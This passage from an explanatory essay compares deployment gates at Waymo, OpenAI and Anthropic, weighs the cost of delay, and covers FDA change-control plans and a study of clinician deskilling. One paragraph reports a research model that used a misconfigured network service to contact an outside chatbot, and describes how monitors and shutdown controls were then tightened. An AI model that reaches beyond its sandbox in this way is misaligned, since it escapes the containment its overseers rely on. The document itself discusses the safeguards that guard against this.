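Waymo's paper *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria the company considers before putting a new version of its driving software into service. They include cybersecurity, collision avoidance in tests, predicted collision risk and obedience to traffic rules. Using many criteria makes it harder for a good average to hide a particular weakness. However, the paper explains the method without disclosing Waymo's pass marks, so an outsider can judge whether the criteria are sensible but not whether a given release met them comfortably.

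OpenAI's gates separate research, use by staff and public release. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, the company sets out the safeguards for each. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves on. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives more detail on what the company checks:

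- **Before staff use**, it tests whether the model gets around restrictions and whether monitors can follow what the model is doing. Some tests replay records of earlier programming work.
- **Before public release**, it runs more tests of safety and alignment and reviews the alerts that monitors raised during staff use. Outside parties also test the most capable models.

Moving a model from research to staff use is a bigger step than one would expect from the number of users. The model runs in isolation during research, but staff use gives it access to the internet and to the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI describes this as a large change in risk.

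An incident on 20 September shows why a decision to proceed must also be quick to reverse. A research model found a misconfigured network service and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That would have saved little time if nobody had given the order, so the more important change may be that runs now pause automatically when monitors detect a connection to the internet.

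Anthropic has introduced a different kind of gate. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before applying that model to research on making future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues for limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Häggström (2026) quotes the passage on the 14-day wait in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei's essay also revealed a delay in training.

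This gate restricts a use that ordinary release criteria can easily overlook, because a model can influence its successors without reaching a customer. But the gate opens after a set time, and the commitment includes no result that would extend the wait. Two weeks can reveal failures that happen quickly, but by Littlewood and Strigini's rule, someone who knows nothing else about a system can infer from 14 days without trouble only an even chance of another 14.

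Häggström calls the 14-day wait wholly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI, in which case the waits would total 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible, to make time for an international agreement. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Either way, the wait would be more useful as a checkpoint if Anthropic stated what it will look for during that time and what finding would stop it from proceeding.

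| Company | What the gate controls | What must happen first | What the published accounts leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | New driving software | A review against twelve criteria | The pass marks |
| OpenAI | Moves from research to staff use to public release | A review of the model and its safeguards | How strong the evidence must be |
| Anthropic | Use of a new model to improve later ones | 14 days | What would extend the wait |

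### The cost of delay

Gates delay useful systems as well as dangerous ones. OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter evidence requirements slow releases. For some systems, people get hurt during the delay. Waymo estimates that its cars avoided 841 injuries over 271 million miles. If that is right, every million miles of driving that a gate postpones results in about three more injuries.

At some gates, delaying deployment for another test does more harm than the test prevents, even though one disaster can be worse than many delays. Suppose the hospital's assistant would prevent two serious medication errors a month, and another month of testing would have an 80% chance of catching a hidden fault that would otherwise cause 30 harmful orders. If the chance that such a fault exists is 10%, the test prevents 2.4 harmful orders on average and is just worth the delay. If earlier testing has already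 lowered that chance to 5%, the test prevents only 1.2, and the hospital would do better to skip it.

The length of the delay also depends on how the hospital designs the gate. Much of the delay has nothing to do with evidence. If the results are ready on the third of the month and the committee meets on the thirtieth, the hospital can save almost four weeks by meeting right away, without weakening any test. An extra month of supervised use also deprives patients of much less than an extra month on a test computer, because during supervised use they already benefit from the assistant's good proposals.

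The calculation works less well for harms that nobody can reverse or contain. The figure of 30 harmful orders is a guess at how many the assistant would place before somebody noticed and switched it off. For an AI agent that can reach external computers, or a model that helps build its successor, it may be impossible to set a sensible upper limit on the harm, so an average based on a guess is a poor reason to hurry.

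### Which stages to repeat after an update

After making a change, the team can repeat the earliest stage whose results the change could affect, and then the later stages that depended on those results.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new drug in the dose table | The checker's tests around the new limits, then orders for that drug through to the record |
| An update to the patient record | Integration tests of the interface, then one full-length run |
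| A new wording for the pharmacist's warning | A short test with pharmacists, then a few weeks of closer monitoring |
| A new language model | All the stages, including a silent trial and supervised use |
| A move to a children's ward | Component tests on children's notes, then a silent trial and supervised use on that ward |

People tend to underestimate changes that don't look like new software, as CrowdStrike did with its rule file. OpenAI also expected an update to GPT-4o to be fairly subtle, and later concluded that no launch is small.

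Under American rules for medical devices, a manufacturer and the regulator can agree on how to retest a device before an update exists. Normally, a manufacturer that significantly changes an approved device has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the manufacturer to submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its original application instead. Under the FDA's 2024 guidance for devices that use AI, the plan should describe the changes the manufacturer intends to make, set out how it will develop and test each one, and assess their benefits and risks, including their effects on one another. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as each passes the agreed tests. If a change fails, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change.

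Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in scans. Its plan for updates might cover retraining the software on images from two new makes of scanner, with a minimum detection rate for each make. Extending the software to a different disease would fall outside the plan, because the device has to stay within its intended use. The regulator judges the test before either side knows how the update will score, which removes much of the temptation to lower the standard.

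This suits changes that a manufacturer can describe in advance. It is harder to apply to the hospital's language model, whose supplier may not know what the next version will do differently. The hospital can at least agree with the supplier to keep the old version available until the new one has passed. Going back to an old version also needs a test, because it may no longer work with the record system if that system has changed since the old version last ran.

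### Why monitoring continues after the last gate

The people around a system can change even if the system stays the same. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a change at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths on the screen. After that, doctors had the AI's help or not depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with examinations done without AI in the three months after.

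| Examinations | Patients | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

When the doctors worked without AI, their detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients were otherwise comparable, the doctors missed adenomas in about one extra patient in 17. Neither a test of the AI alone nor a trial limited to examinations in which doctors used it could have revealed this.

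The study doesn't prove that using AI caused the decline. The researchers didn't randomly choose which doctors would be exposed to AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed. Workload is an obvious candidate, because the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The third row of the table also shows that, even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it in the earlier period. That difference could be due to chance, or something could have been lowering detection in every examination, with or without AI. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, among other things, but they couldn't adjust for causes that nobody recorded.

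The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the results are weak evidence about beginners, who might lose less skill because they have less of it, or might never learn it. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline continues, levels off or reverses with practice. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a longer period and then test all of them without it.

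The finding is still plausible enough for the hospital to check its own staff, which it can do cheaply if it starts early. Before the hospital introduces the assistant, pharmacists review invented orders that contain known errors. They repeat the exercise every few months with new orders of similar difficulty, without the assistant's help. A similar group does the same on wards that don't use the assistant, so that the hospital can separate the assistant's effect from other influences, such as a bad winter.

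The hospital should also decide beforehand how to respond to a decline, such as by scheduling regular shifts without the assistant or bringing back the second check. The result matters most when the assistant fails, because the plan for switching it off assumes that the pharmacists can still catch a thousandfold overdose on their own. That ability was last tested before they had the assistant.
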